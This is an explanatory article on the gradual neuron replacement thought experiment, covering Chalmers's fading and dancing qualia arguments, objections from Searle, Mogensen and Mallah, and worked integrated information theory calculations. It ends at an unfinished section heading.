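# Gradual neuron replacement and theories that tie experience to causal structure

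## Background: what experience might depend on

Gradual neuron replacement is a thought experiment in the philosophy of mind. A surgeon replaces a person's neurons one at a time with parts that do the same job but work differently inside, until none of the original neurons remain. The person goes on talking and acting as before. Philosophers use the case to ask whether conscious experience depends on living neurons, a pattern of activity that many materials could carry, or a particular kind of physical connection among the parts.

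Gradual neuron replacement poses the greatest challenge to theories that tie experience to a system's internal causal structure, meaning the way its physical parts act on one another. The main one is integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi first proposed in 2004. IIT implies that replacing neurons with some substitutes would make the person's experience shrink or vanish while their speech and behaviour stayed the same. Critics treat this as a reason to reject such theories, but some defenders accept it.

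### One neuron and its substitute

Suppose a woman looks at a ripe tomato and sees red. A neuron in her visual cortex, the part of the brain that handles signals from the eyes, contributes to this. Chemical signals from other cells determine whether it fires, which in turn affects the cells it signals to. Now suppose a surgeon replaces this neuron with a silicon chip. *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, by the philosopher David Chalmers (1995), describes how such a chip might work. Tiny transducers convert incoming electrical signals and ions into a digital signal, the chip computes on it, and effectors convert the result back into electrical and chemical output. If the output always matches what the neuron would have produced, no neighbouring cell receives anything different. The woman still calls the tomato red and still picks it out from an orange one.

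If a silicon part replaces one of a person's roughly hundred billion neurons, few people would doubt that she still sees red as she did before. It is much less obvious whether she does once her whole visual cortex, or her whole brain, is silicon.

"Experience" here means what it is like for a subject to see, hear, feel or think something. Philosophers also call this phenomenal consciousness, and call the qualities of experience qualia. Experience is different from the woman's ability to sort tomatoes by colour or to report their colour when asked. A camera with a loudspeaker could sort and report, but most people would not conclude that it sees red the way she does.

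The chip preserves the brain's functional organization, which is the pattern of causal interaction among the brain's parts, described in enough detail to determine its behaviour. Chalmers specifies such an organization using only the number of components, the possible states of each component, and how each component's next state and the system's output depend on the previous states of all the components and on the input. Any physical system that can be divided into components with matching states and dependencies has that organization, whether it is made of cells or silicon.

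A part or system is functionally equivalent to the one it replaces if the two have the same functional organization at a stated level of detail. The chip is equivalent to the neuron at the level of whole neurons, since it gives the same output for the same input, but not one level down, since it has no ion channels and no proteins to open and close them. Chalmers remarks that, at a coarser level, the two hemispheres of a brain probably realize a simple organization with two components. Two brains could share that organization and have almost nothing else in common.

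Whether two systems do the same thing depends on how finely we describe them. For Chalmers, the description must be fine enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do. He thinks the level of neurons probably suffices in the brain, though a coarser one might. He also requires the two systems to be in corresponding states, since otherwise a sleeping twin would count as sharing the organization of a waking one. Andreas Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, points out that the behavioural standard could allow larger replacements too. A module that replaced a whole patch of cortex might leave behaviour unchanged without containing anything that corresponds to a single cell.

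Some functionalists specify the level of description that matters for experience. The philosopher Andy Clark defends what he calls microfunctionalism, which sets this level at about that of a neural network. He concedes that a system with large functional units could match a person's organization and still lack experience, but he takes this as an objection to coarse descriptions, not to functionalism itself.

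### Laws of nature, and what they attach to

Chalmers distinguishes the strength of the laws that connect experience to the physical world from their shape. Their strength is how tightly they bind experience to the physical world, and their shape is which physical features they bind it to.

Physicalists and property dualists disagree about how strongly experience depends on the physical. Physicalists hold that experience is nothing over and above physical processes, so anything physically identical to the woman looking at the tomato must see red. Property dualists hold that experience is a further feature of the world, which accompanies certain physical processes because of psychophysical laws. They think these laws could have been different, just as the law of gravity could have been. A property dualist need not believe in souls, and can agree that in our world every physical duplicate of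 the woman has the same experience.

The gradual replacement argument is about whether any law linking physical systems to the experience of red would apply to neurons specifically or to any system with the right pattern of dependencies. It therefore deals with natural possibility, meaning what the laws of our world allow. Logical possibility is much wider and includes anything that involves no contradiction. A silicon copy of the woman that talks about red and experiences nothing seems conceivable, but that does not show whether the laws of nature permit it. Chalmers compares this to the fact that a world without relativity is intelligible, which is no evidence against Einstein's theory.

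Chalmers's own answer is the principle of organizational invariance, which says that any system with the same fine-grained functional organization as a system that has experiences will have exactly the same kind of experiences. He claims this only as a matter of natural law. Mogensen cites the philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao in connection with the idea that, under the actual laws of nature, only neurons and their supporting cells could do everything a brain does. If so, a silicon equivalent of a person is naturally impossible. The principle is conditional, so it would still be true, but it would have no silicon cases to apply to. Chalmers says much the same about the suggestion that no computer could calculate what a neuron does. Anyone who rules out silicon equivalents in this way would need to explain why no substitute of any kind could work. It would not be enough to show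 that a chip would be too bulky to fit in the skull.

Even a physicalist who identifies the experience of red with some physical process has to say what makes that process the experience. Arnold Zuboff's *Thoughts About a Solution to the Mind-Body Problem* illustrates this with the experience of seeing a red triangle. Zuboff, like many physicalists, identifies this experience with the stretch of processing in the visual cortex that has the right causes and effects. But as a functionalist, he thinks the processing owes its mental character entirely to its causal role, while his physicalist opponents think the character belongs to the processing itself. They therefore expect different results when a surgeon replaces that part of the brain.

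### Organization, material or causal structure

If experience depends on functional organization, a silicon system could have it, and so in principle could stranger systems. The philosopher Ned Block imagined the population of China organized to function like a brain, and found it bizarre to suppose that a group mind would result. Chalmers replies that it is no less strange that a mass of neurons should give rise to experience, and yet it does. Such exchanges tend to end in a stand-off, with each side reporting its intuitions about a whole outlandish system. Gradual replacement is meant to break the stand-off. It starts with a person who plainly has experiences, and the question is at which step, and how, those experiences could disappear without the person noticing.

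On a second view, the material matters. Mogensen describes a version in which experience is a particular kind of functional organization *of neural tissue*, much as water is the liquid form of H2O. Another liquid might be clear and drinkable and still not be water. Similarly, a silicon system might reproduce every dependency in the brain and still lack experience, because the dependencies would not hold among nerve cells. Mogensen argues only that Chalmers's argument does not rule this view out.

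The philosopher John Searle is often placed here, though his stated position is less definite. In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), he argued that no program is enough for thinking by itself, and that only brains and machines with equivalent internal causal powers could think. The paper does not specify which causal powers a machine would need, and a machine without any cells could have them.

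Causal-structure theories can be read as one way of filling that gap. They hold that experience depends on how a system's physical parts act on one another, so two systems can do the same things but differ in what they experience. IIT goes further and identifies an experience with such a structure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* illustrates the idea with a digital camera. Each light sensor responds to its own spot of the scene and has no effect on the other sensors. The picture is informative to somebody who looks at it, but the sensors as a whole have no effect on themselves. Neurons do act on one another, and IIT locates experience in that mutual influence. IIT therefore implies that only systems with physical feedback loops, whether neural or computational, can have experiences.

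Feedback is also central to recurrent processing theory, which the neuroscientist Victor Lamme developed. On this theory, a person sees something consciously when later visual areas send signals back to earlier ones, and a single forward sweep through the visual system is not enough. Whether this makes it a causal-structure theory depends on what counts as feedback. If the signals must physically travel back, a device that only calculated their effects would not meet the requirement. If a loop in a program counts, the theory is closer to functionalism.

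### Two ways to replace a neuron

A system can keep its functional organization and lose its causal structure, as a very small example shows. This is not obvious, because functional organization is itself defined in causal terms.

Suppose two neurons, A and B, each fire if and only if the other fired a moment earlier. Their functional organization consists of two components with two states each, where the next state of each component copies the last state of the other. An engineer could replace the pair with two artificial cells and run one wire from A to B and another from B to A. When the new A fires, a pulse goes down the wire and makes B fire. This is a neuromorphic replacement, in which each artificial neuron has physical connections to its neighbours like those of the original, so the causal structure is preserved.

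The engineer could instead store two numbers in a computer's memory, one for A and one for B. At each tick a processor reads both, works out what each neuron would do next, and writes in the new values. This is an emulating replacement, which computes what a neuron would have done and passes on the result. The numbers go through the same sequence as the neurons did. The dependencies hold as well, because changing A's number would change B's at the next tick. But every influence between the two memory cells passes through the processor, which might also be updating a billion other neurons, and no wire connects the cells directly.

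Chalmers thinks the dependencies are enough for experience. He imagines replacing neurons with tiny people, who then take over one another's tasks and keep written records until one person does all the work. If the brain's causal organization survives, "even if it is only among a system of marks on paper", he thinks the same arguments suggest that the system has experiences. A causal-structure theorist looks at the physical units and what each does to the others, so the two wired cells and the busy processor count as very different machines. IIT quantifies the difference by how much causal power each system would lose if it were cut into parts.

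The three views therefore differ on whether experience survives when neuromorphic parts replace neurons and when an outside computer takes over the neurons' function. Experience survives both replacements if it follows functional organization, and neither if it requires neural tissue. On a causal-structure theory, which does not rule out experience in silicon, experience survives neuromorphic replacement but shrinks or disappears when the outside computer takes over.

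A digital chip that takes the neuron's place, like the one Chalmers describes, is harder to classify. It is an emulating replacement because it computes, but it still exchanges signals with the neuron's old neighbours. Much of the brain's original structure remains intact if the whole chip counts as one unit, but the structure is entirely different if each of the chip's thousands of transistors counts as a unit. A causal-structure theory needs a rule for choosing between these descriptions before it can predict anything about the case.

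### Early versions of the case

The replacement story came out of the debate over Searle's 1980 article, in which he imagined himself in a room, following English instructions for manipulating Chinese symbols and producing fluent replies without understanding Chinese. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn (1980) introduced the idea of swapping brain cells for integrated circuits in *The ‘causal power’ of machines*, a commentary in the same journal. In the passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* quotes, each chip keeps the input-output function of the cell it replaces, and the person goes on speaking as before, "except that you would eventually stop meaning anything by it". Pylyshyn's version is about losing meaning, and later writers asked the same question about experience.

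The encyclopedia's article also describes a remote-control version, which it links to 1984 work by David Cole and Robert Foelber. A disease disables a neuron in Otto's brain, and surgeons install an artificial one beside it. When other neurons stimulate the artificial one, a light goes on in Searle's room. Searle works valves and switches as his program directs, and a radio link makes the device release its neurotransmitter. As the disease spreads, Searle takes over more and more neurons without knowing what he is doing, and Otto doesn't know about Searle. This is a pure case of emulating replacement, with a man in place of the outside computer.

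In *Against Neural Chauvinism*, Cuda (1985) describes homunculi who replace the neurons of a man called Fred one by one, over about a trillion operations, with Fred living normally for a few days between them. By the end, nearly all the homunculi have put away their neuron manipulators. They call out to each other what state each missing neuron would have been in, and each keeps track by listening to the rest. Only the homunculi at the edges still read and adjust real cells, so that signals can get in and out. Cuda argues, against Searle, that Fred is fully conscious at every stage. Fred's brain ends up with one homunculus for each neuron, whereas Otto's failing neurons all depend on one man in a room. That difference is irrelevant on a functional theory, but on a causal-structure theory it could determine what Otto and Fred experience.

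## The thought experiments: fading and dancing qualia

Several philosophers argued from neuron replacement before Chalmers did, but later writers mostly respond to his version, which he presented in two parts in a 1995 paper. He uses the fading qualia argument against the idea that a functional equivalent of a conscious person could have no experience at all, and the dancing qualia argument against the idea that it could have different experience, such as seeing blue where the person sees red. He went through both arguments again a year later in *The Conscious Mind* and answered more objections.

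### Fading qualia

Imagine a man, whom Mogensen calls Dave, at a basketball game. He sees bright red and yellow uniforms, hears the crowd shouting and has a throbbing headache. Now imagine Robot, a functional equivalent of Dave with silicon chips in place of neurons, which receives the same inputs and makes the same remarks. Chalmers assumes, in order to refute the assumption, that Robot experiences nothing because it is silicon. His argument can be set out like this:

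1. Suppose a system like Robot is naturally possible: it has Dave's functional organization and no experience.
2. Then a series of systems could lead from Dave to Robot. Each has one more chip and one fewer neuron than the system before it, and all of them have Dave's functional organization.
3. Dave has vivid experience and Robot has none, so along the series experience either vanishes in a single step or fades gradually.
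4. It is very implausible that replacing one neuron would make vivid experience vanish.
5. If experience fades, some system in the middle has only faint experience but judges, as Dave does, that its experience is vivid. This system is conscious and rational, and its thinking works as well as Dave's.
6. It is very implausible that such a system could be so badly wrong about its own experience.
7. So it is very implausible that a functional equivalent of Dave could lack experience.

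Speaks's (2018) teaching handout *Fading qualia and dancing qualia* shortens this argument to two premises: absent qualia are possible only if fading qualia are, and fading qualia are not possible. This version is easier to remember, but it leaves out the possibility that qualia disappear suddenly, which an opponent might accept.

The series starts with a single chip and its transducers, as in the case of the woman and the tomato. When the surgeon replaces a neighbouring neuron too, she swaps the transducers between the two chips for a digital link, since they no longer need chemicals to communicate. The silicon region grows, with chemical signalling remaining only at its edges, until no neurons are left. Some objectors doubt that a tiny chip could hold enough neurotransmitter to keep signalling to neighbouring neurons. Chalmers replies that a small reservoir would do, because the chip only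 has to match the neuron it replaced for a few seconds.

He also says that it does not matter how a chip produces its output. It could simulate the processes inside the neuron or look up the output in a stored table, so the argument covers many kinds of substitute. A causal-structure theorist would object that a table and a simulation have different internal workings even when they give identical outputs.

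### Why not a sudden loss?

If replacing a single neuron ended all of Dave's experience, a surgeon could swap that neuron for a chip and back again, and his experience would vanish and return. Any threshold, whether half the neurons or a quarter, would look arbitrary. Chalmers adds that one could also replace the critical neuron itself a little at a time, until replacing a few molecules eliminated everything Dave sees and hears.

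Chalmers's main objection to sudden disappearance is that it would require a brute jump, whereas in every fundamental law of nature that we know, one quantity depends continuously on another. Even in chaotic systems, where tiny causes have huge effects, the dependence is continuous, so there are intermediate cases between the two extremes. An analogous loss of experience would therefore be a case of fading. Chalmers concedes that nobody can disprove sudden disappearance.

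Mogensen points out that the blinking may be less absurd than it sounds. Some researchers take seriously the hypothesis that ordinary experience comes in separate frames with gaps between them. If it does, we would not notice the gaps, because nobody would be there to notice them. This weakens the argument from blinking but not the objection to discontinuous laws.

### Joe

The remaining possibility is that experience fades gradually. Chalmers imagines Joe, a system halfway along the series whose brain has both living neurons and chips. By hypothesis, Joe's experience has faded a good deal without disappearing. He may see tepid pink where Dave sees bright red, hear a roaring crowd as a distant rumble, and feel a headache as a mild twinge. Many shades that look different to Dave look the same to Joe, since otherwise all the distinctions would vanish together at the end, which would be another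 sudden loss.

Joe still talks exactly like Dave. He exclaims about the bright uniforms and may complain about the noise. If someone asks him to compare two similar reds, he distinguishes them correctly and reports that they look different. He is wrong about nearly everything he says about his experience, and he has no way to correct these errors.

Experience also fades when someone falls asleep, but the person's functioning fades with it. A drowsy man does not judge that he is wide awake and seeing vivid colours. A dog probably has a poorer experience of colour than we do, but it is also worse at telling colours apart. Joe tells colours apart as well as Dave does, and only his experience has declined. Some patients with brain damage deny that they are blind, but Chalmers replies that their reasoning is impaired, while Joe's is not.

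The series may also remind readers of the paradox of the heap. A million grains of sand make a heap, and removing one grain never turns a heap into something else, so a single grain is a heap. That reasoning fails because being a heap is a matter of degree. Chalmers says his argument allows that experience is a matter of degree too. He rejects the intermediate cases because of the error they would involve, and the only sudden step he rules out is a large one, from rich experience to none.

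Another worry is that if the argument works for functional equivalents, it may also work for anything that merely behaves like Dave. Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a response to every possible pattern of inputs in one table, and few people would call it conscious. Chalmers replies that such a machine need not share Dave's judgements, any more than a perfect actor shares those of the character he plays, so an intermediate system would not have to be wrong about anything. He also doubts that anyone could turn Dave into such a machine in small steps without changing Dave's behaviour along the way.

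The reply depends heavily on the size of the lookup table. Chalmers accepts a chip that looks up the output of one neuron, but he does not extend the argument to a single table for a whole brain. A table that replaced a million neurons would be an intermediate case, where the question is whether the system still has enough internal organization to ensure that it makes the same judgements as Dave.

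### Why Joe cannot notice

Chalmers argues that Joe would not notice the colours going pale, because there is "no room" in the system for any new belief. Unless beliefs are independent of the physical world, a new belief requires some difference in what goes on inside the believer, even if it never affects what he says or does. But Joe's brain goes through the same pattern of states as Dave's. Each of his remaining neurons fires exactly when its counterpart in Dave fires, and in Dave those neurons help to support the belief that the uniforms are bright.

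An opponent who thinks that silicon has no mental life can't easily locate the new belief in the chips either. The only remaining option is that some interaction between chips and neurons produces the belief without altering any of the processing, which Chalmers dismisses as magic. If a belief could change in that way, he says, thought would be detached from the workings of the brain, like a disembodied mind.

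This reasoning firmly supports the claim that Joe does not acquire a new belief that his experience has faded. It gives weaker support to the claim that he keeps Dave's old belief that his experience is vivid. Chalmers says that Joe believes this "on a functional construal" of belief, meaning that a state counts as a belief because of what it does. Someone who thinks that beliefs about experience depend on more than their function could agree that Joe has no new beliefs but question whether he still has the old ones.

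### Searle's patient

Searle's *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) tells the story from the patient's point of view. The patient is slowly going blind, and doctors restore his vision by putting silicon chips in his visual cortex. His brain keeps deteriorating and they keep adding chips, until he can hear them rattling in his skull. In one of the outcomes Searle describes, the patient's mental life continues unchanged. In another, it continues but his body becomes paralysed, so he hears the doctors conclude that he is brain dead and cannot tell them otherwise.

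In the outcome that matters here, the patient's experience shrinks while his behaviour stays normal. The doctors hold up a red object and ask what he sees. He wants to cry out that he is going blind, but he hears his own voice saying, "I see a red object in front of me." Eventually his experience disappears, and observers still notice no change.

If Searle's case were possible, Chalmers's argument would fail, because it relies on Joe being wrong about his experience. Searle's patient is right about his experience but has lost control of what he says. Chalmers replies that the patient's amazement and his desire to cry out are new mental states, and that a brain that works exactly as it did before could not have them. He can just about imagine that silicon might turn a red experience blue. But going from enjoying a basketball game to believing oneself trapped in a horror film is a much larger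 change, and it is a change in thought, so he argues that it would have to correspond to a change in functional organization.

Searle and Chalmers are partly discussing different things. Searle presents his outcomes as conceivable, to show that behaviour is neither sufficient nor necessary for a mind. He thinks it empirically absurd that silicon could fully duplicate the causal powers of neurons. The shrinking case, as he explains it, also differs from Chalmers's series. He supposes that the parts of the brain that sustain consciousness deteriorate while the chips reproduce the input-output functions of the whole central nervous system, which does not require each chip to do the job of one neuron. Chips that took over speech might leave the surviving neurons in a state they would never have reached in a healthy brain, and that state could be the patient's horror. But the brain's functional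 organization would then have changed, so the principle of organizational invariance would not apply.

Chalmers accepts something close to this for a different operation. Suppose a surgeon rewires Dave's visual inputs so that blue objects affect the central areas of his brain as red ones used to, and then rewires the outputs so that his behaviour does not change. Chalmers thinks Dave would notice the change and feel as if a puppeteer were interfering with his actions. Dave can have the extra beliefs in this case because the central areas of his brain are in a different state. Searle's scene is therefore coherent, but it does not describe a person whose functional organization stays fixed.

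### Dancing qualia

Even if every functional equivalent of Dave has some experience, it might not have his experience. Robot might see blue where Dave sees red. The fading argument does not rule this out, because the systems in between could see some intermediate colour without being wrong about anything. Where they claimed to see a difference between two shades they would see one, and where they claimed that a colour was vivid it would be vivid. Chalmers therefore has to arrange for one person to undergo the change:

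1. Suppose that two systems with the same functional organization, in corresponding states, can have different experiences. Dave sees red and his silicon equivalent sees blue.
2. Then the series between them contains two systems that differ in no more than a tenth of their parts and whose experiences differ noticeably.
3. A surgeon could install the circuit that distinguishes one of these systems as a backup in the head of the other, with a switch between the original circuit and the backup.
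4. Flipping the switch would make the person the same, in every way that matters, as the other system, so that person would then have the other system's experience.
5. The flip would leave the person's functional organization as it would have been anyway, so the person would form no new belief and would notice nothing.
6. It is extremely implausible that a rational person who is paying full attention could fail to notice such a change.
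7. So it is extremely implausible that two systems with the same functional organization could differ in this way.

The figure of a tenth comes from dividing the series into ten steps, with the surgeon replacing another 10 percent of the brain at each. Red and blue are so different that ten unnoticeable steps could not lead from one to the other, so at least one step must make a noticeable difference. Chalmers takes the two systems on either side of that step, supposes for simplicity that they are Dave and a man called Bill, and has Dave see red and Bill see blue. They differ physically only in a small region where Dave has neurons and Bill has chips.

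A surgeon now builds a copy of Bill's chip circuit and puts it in Dave's head. Both circuits can receive the same inputs all the time, so they stay in step, and a switch determines which one affects the rest of the brain. When the switch flips from the neurons to the chips, Dave becomes almost exactly like Bill, and his experience of the red apple he is looking at turns blue. Someone could flip the switch repeatedly, so that red and blue "dance" before his eyes, and Dave would carry on as normal.

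As in Joe's case, Dave doesn't notice the change because he can't form a new belief about it. His processing after the flip is the same as it would have been without it, so he never thinks "my experience just changed" or even pauses. His error is harder to accept than Joe's because the change is sudden, large and right in front of him. Joe is wrong about what his experience is like, and Dave would also be wrong about whether it is changing.

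Chalmers adds that if experience depended on details other than function, our qualia might already be dancing, since the molecules in our neurons change all the time and natural selection would keep only function constant. We dismiss that idea because we assume we would notice a large change, but anyone who allows dancing qualia has given up that assumption. Chalmers concludes that functional organization is the only principled place to draw the line between changes that affect experience and changes that don't. A causal-structure theorist can draw it at causal structure instead. On such a theory, molecular changes that preserve the brain's causal structure would also preserve experience, but moving the same function to a differently structured device would not. That answers the charge of arbitrariness, but Dave still fails to notice the switch.

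### Loopholes in the switching case

The argument does not rule out every possible difference. A surgeon cannot switch in a circuit that runs much faster or slower than the rest of the brain, so speed could in theory affect experience, and so could a person's distant past. Chalmers finds neither idea attractive. He asks why speed should matter if nothing else that preserves organization does, and why someone's place of birth should affect what they see now except through its effects on their brain.

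The argument also fails to rule out very small inversions, because ten unnoticeable steps could lead from dark red to a slightly darker red. Larger steps would help, but replacing half the brain at once might create a new person, who could not compare the new experience with the old one. Chalmers thinks the limit for a single step might be 20 or 25 percent of the brain. He points out that colour experience probably depends on a small part of the visual cortex, so a surgeon could replace all the relevant tissue at once without coming near that limit.

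Another objection is that Dave might not notice changes in experience at the edge of his attention, just as people can miss large changes in a part of a picture they are not concentrating on. Chalmers replies that experience would then depend on functional organization when Dave attended to it and on something else when he did not. Green that had replaced red at the edge of his vision would presumably have to turn back to red as soon as he looked at it.

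In the book, Chalmers called the switching case the more convincing one. He used it against absent as well as inverted qualia, since switching could make experience alternate in vividness just as it could in colour. Mogensen reports that Chalmers now considers the fading argument stronger.

### What kind of impossibility

Chalmers considers both fading and dancing qualia logically possible, though dancing qualia only barely. He concludes that they are very unlikely to be naturally possible, because accepting them means accepting that a rational being's judgements can fail to match its experience on a large scale. He compares the scenarios to Schrödinger's cat, which shows what supporters of each interpretation of quantum mechanics must accept without settling which interpretation is right. Likewise, the argument does not refute an opponent who is willing to accept fading qualia, but it shows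 that the position commits them to more than it seemed to.

Another reason the arguments cannot show that functional organization logically guarantees experience is that they start from the fact that Dave has experiences, which we know only from the actual world. At most they show that if one system with his organization has a certain experience, any other system with that organization has it too. Chalmers calls the resulting position nonreductive functionalism. It holds that functional organization is enough for experience by natural law, but that experience is something more than functional organization.

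Chalmers extends the argument to Block's population of China. Engineers could expand a silicon brain until it filled many square miles and slow it down until people could handle its signals. People could then replace the chips one at a time. Chalmers argues that either experience survives these changes or some system along the way is wrong about its own experience, as Joe is. In 2010 he applied the reasoning to mind uploading, the transfer of a person's mental life to a computer, and argued that experience would survive if the transfer were gradual. A causal-structure theorist is most likely to resist this application, because it ends with a computer replacing the whole brain.

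Performing the dancing qualia experiment would not help decide whether experience changes with the switch. Chalmers says that a surgeon could in principle install the backup circuit in him, but that there would be no point, because he would report a constant red and become more convinced than ever that organization determines experience. He thinks the evidence would be hard to dispute. But a theorist who believes that Chalmers's experience would change also expects that report, since the report depends on functional organization, which the switch preserves.

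### What a causal-structure theorist could deny

A causal-structure theorist has no quarrel with the claim that functional organization stays fixed during replacement. The premises open to denial are these:

- One small physical change cannot cause a large change in experience.
- Experience that does not vanish at once must fade in the way that Joe's does.
- Joe keeps Dave's beliefs about his experience.
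- An idle circuit in Dave's head makes no difference to his experience.
- A rational, attentive person cannot be badly wrong about his experience or miss a large change in it.

IIT gives a reason to doubt that small changes must have small effects. It assigns experience to a set of parts that scores higher on a measure of causal power than any set overlapping it. The scores might change smoothly as a surgeon replaced neurons, but the set with the highest score could change abruptly, much as a few votes can change who wins an election. Chalmers says that continuous dependencies cannot combine to produce a discontinuous one, but a rule that picks out the highest score can turn smoothly changing scores into an abrupt change. He could reply that such a rule is itself a brute discontinuity in the laws of nature, which he finds implausible.

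Experience might also shrink instead of growing dim. In *The partial brain thought experiment*, Mallah imagines removing parts of a brain and feeding the remainder exactly the signals that the missing parts would have sent. Suppose the whole brain adds 23 and 45 and gets 68. A partial brain without the parts that handle units might work out only that two tens and four tens make six tens. It would still believe it had done the sum, because its inputs would be normal. Mallah is a functionalist, but he points out that opponents of functionalism could describe replacement in the same way, with only the surviving neurons contributing experience.

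On this picture, Joe may see part of the scene as vividly as ever and the rest not at all, instead of seeing pale uniforms. That seems closer to what a causal-structure theorist should expect, since the surviving neurons may still act on one another as before. But Joe is no less mistaken, because if the parts of his brain that support his beliefs remained and his visual areas did not, he would still believe that he was seeing. Mogensen offers another alternative, on which it is indeterminate whether Joe has any experience at all.

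Chalmers's reply to another critic, Mark Bishop, suggests a way to deny that Joe keeps Dave's beliefs. As Mallah tells it, Bishop imagined replacing a computer's components with parts that simply run through a fixed sequence of states. The parts would do the right thing on this occasion but would not have responded correctly to any other input. Bishop reasoned that if the fading argument is sound, experience should survive this replacement too. Chalmers replied that the change would gradually destroy the system's beliefs, so the argument would not apply. Mallah observes that an opponent could say the same about replacing neurons with silicon. Joe would then not be wrong about his experience, because he would be losing the beliefs along with it.

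This works poorly when the surgeon replaces only part of the brain. Mallah raises this difficulty against Chalmers's reply to Bishop, and it applies equally to anyone who borrows that reply. Suppose the surgeon replaces Dave's visual areas but not the neurons that support his judgements. Those neurons still act on one another as before, so there is little reason to think he has lost his beliefs. A theorist would have to say that a belief about seeing red also depends on the visual areas.

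A weaker objection is that the idle circuit matters to Dave's experience. The circuit plays no part in his functional organization, but a causal-structure theorist might think that its physical connections count even when it has no effect on the rest of the brain. If they did, installing the backup could change Dave's experience before anyone touched the switch. Chalmers allows for a version in which the circuit is disconnected at both ends until it takes over, which would remove this complication.

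The remaining premise is that a rational person cannot be so wrong about his own experience. Chalmers supports it by saying that Joe has no malfunction, since his processes are functionally the same as Dave's. Mogensen reports Block's objection that Joe's introspection is misfiring completely, and that counting only functional differences as malfunctions begs the question. Mogensen thinks the assumptions about introspection need a firmer basis, but he finds Joe's situation so bizarre that he would not be surprised if someone could repair the argument.

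## The calculations: same function, different cause-effect structure

A causal-structure theorist who rejects Chalmers's conclusion needs a way to tell which systems have the right structure. IIT supplies a calculation that takes a description of how a set of parts affect one another and gives an answer about which of those parts, if any, share an experience and how rich that experience is. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues presented the current version in a 2022 preprint, *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, and published a revised version in 2023.

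Albantakis and colleagues start from experience rather than from the brain. Someone who wakes up and sees a white wall, her bed and her own body has an experience that exists for her. It is specific, because the scene looks this way and no other. It is unified, because she does not see the left side separately from the right, and definite, because it includes the scene in front of her but not the wall behind her head. It is also structured, since her body is on the bed and the bed is in the room. They hold that every conceivable experience has these features, and they require whatever underlies an experience to have a physical counterpart of each, stated in terms of causes and effects. They describe this translation as an inference to a good explanation, so a reader could accept the features and still doubt the mathematics.

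### A table of what would happen next

The calculation needs a set of units, each of which an experimenter could observe and put into a chosen state. She sets the whole system to every possible state in turn and records the probability of each next state in a transition probability table. For three units that can be on or off, the table has eight rows and eight columns. Because she sets the states, the table also covers what the system would do in states it may never reach by itself.

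Albantakis and colleagues note that the physical properties of the parts play no additional role in the calculation, so a silicon unit and a neuron with the same entries in the table count the same.

For A and B, the two neurons from the first section that copy each other, the table is short enough to write as a list:

| A and B now | A and B next |
|---|---|
| off, off | off, off |
| on, off | off, on |
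| off, on | on, off |
| on, on | on, on |

Each next state in the right-hand column has a probability of 1, and every other next state has a probability of 0.

### Cause and effect information

Suppose that A is on and B is off. The next state, with A off and B on, then has a probability of 1. If all four current states were equally likely, it would have a probability of only 1/4. IIT measures how much the current state does to bring about the next one with this formula:

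effect information = p × log₂(p / q)

Here p is the probability of the next state given the current one, and q is the next state's average probability over all possible current states. For the pair this gives 1 × log₂(1 ÷ 1/4) = 2 intrinsic bits, or ibits. IIT makes a similar calculation backwards in time. Only one earlier state, with A off and B on, could have led to the present one, so the cause information is also 2 ibits.

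The factor p in front of the logarithm matters when the units are unreliable. If each neuron copied the other correctly only nine times in ten, p would be 0.81 and the effect information would be 0.81 × log₂(0.81 ÷ 0.25), or about 1.37 ibits. Without the factor it would be about 1.70. The factor also means that a larger system can have less effect information than a smaller one. A single unit whose next state is certain has 1 ibit. Adding a unit that behaves like a coin toss halves this to 0.5, and adding another such unit halves it again. When several next states are possible, the one with the highest value is, in IIT, the state that the system specifies.

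### The least damaging cut

The pair has causal power over itself, but two separate neurons that each copied their own last state would also score 2 ibits. IIT therefore has to show that the power belongs to the pair as a whole, which it does by cutting the system into parts and measuring how much is lost. *System Integrated Information* (Marshall, Grasso and colleagues, 2023) sets out φs, the measure IIT 4.0 uses for this.

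Cutting a connection in IIT means replacing its signal with a coin toss. Cutting the wire from A to B gives B a probability of 1/2 of being on at the next step. A still turns off for certain, since its input is intact. The probability of the whole next state therefore falls from 1 to 1/2, a loss of 1 × log₂(1 ÷ 1/2) = 1 bit. Cutting both wires lowers the probability to 1/4, a loss of 2 bits.

The least damaging cut determines the score, on the principle that a system is only as unified as it is at its weakest point. Because large cuts sever more connections than small ones, IIT compares cuts by dividing each loss by the number of connections the cut could affect. That number is one for the one-way cut and two for the two-way cut, so the loss is 1 bit per connection for both and they tie. Albantakis and colleagues resolve such ties in favour of the cut with the larger total loss, so the pair's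 φs is 2 ibits. The opposite rule would make it 1, which is still above zero. The cause side gives the same result here, and where the two sides differ, IIT uses the smaller value.

With the wire from B to A removed and an outside signal driving A, B still copies A, but causal power within the pair runs in one direction only. One of the possible cuts replaces B's influence on A with a coin toss. B has no influence on A, so this cut changes no probability, and φs is zero. φs is also zero for a chain of a thousand units, because nothing travels back to the first unit. For φs to be above zero, every unit must be able to affect every other, directly or through intermediate units.

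### Which units, and how large

A brain contains a vast number of overlapping sets of neurons, and many of them could have a φs above zero. Where sets overlap, IIT assigns a single experience to the set with the highest φs, which it calls a complex. In a three-unit example from the published *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, all three units together have a φs of 0.13, two of them have 0.17, and one of those two has 0.04 alone. The pair is the complex, and the third unit is part of its background. IIT then repeats the search among the remaining units until it has divided the whole network into non-overlapping complexes.

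Under IIT, a small difference in φs can determine whether a set of units has experience. Another network in the paper has six units with a φs of 0.15, but four of those units together have a φs of 0.27. Although the six units behave as an integrated whole and could carry out complicated functions, according to IIT they have no experience as a group because the four units exclude the larger set.

The same principle determines what counts as a unit. One could describe a brain in terms of molecules, neurons or groups of neurons, and in steps of a millisecond or a minute. IIT selects the description that gives the complex the highest φs. It also requires a large unit to be more integrated than any of its parts, so loosely connected pieces can't be grouped together and treated as a neuron. A causal-structure theory needs this rule to classify Chalmers's digital chip. Applying it to a real chip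 would mean repeating the calculation at every level of detail, which is not feasible for anything so large.

### From φs to Φ

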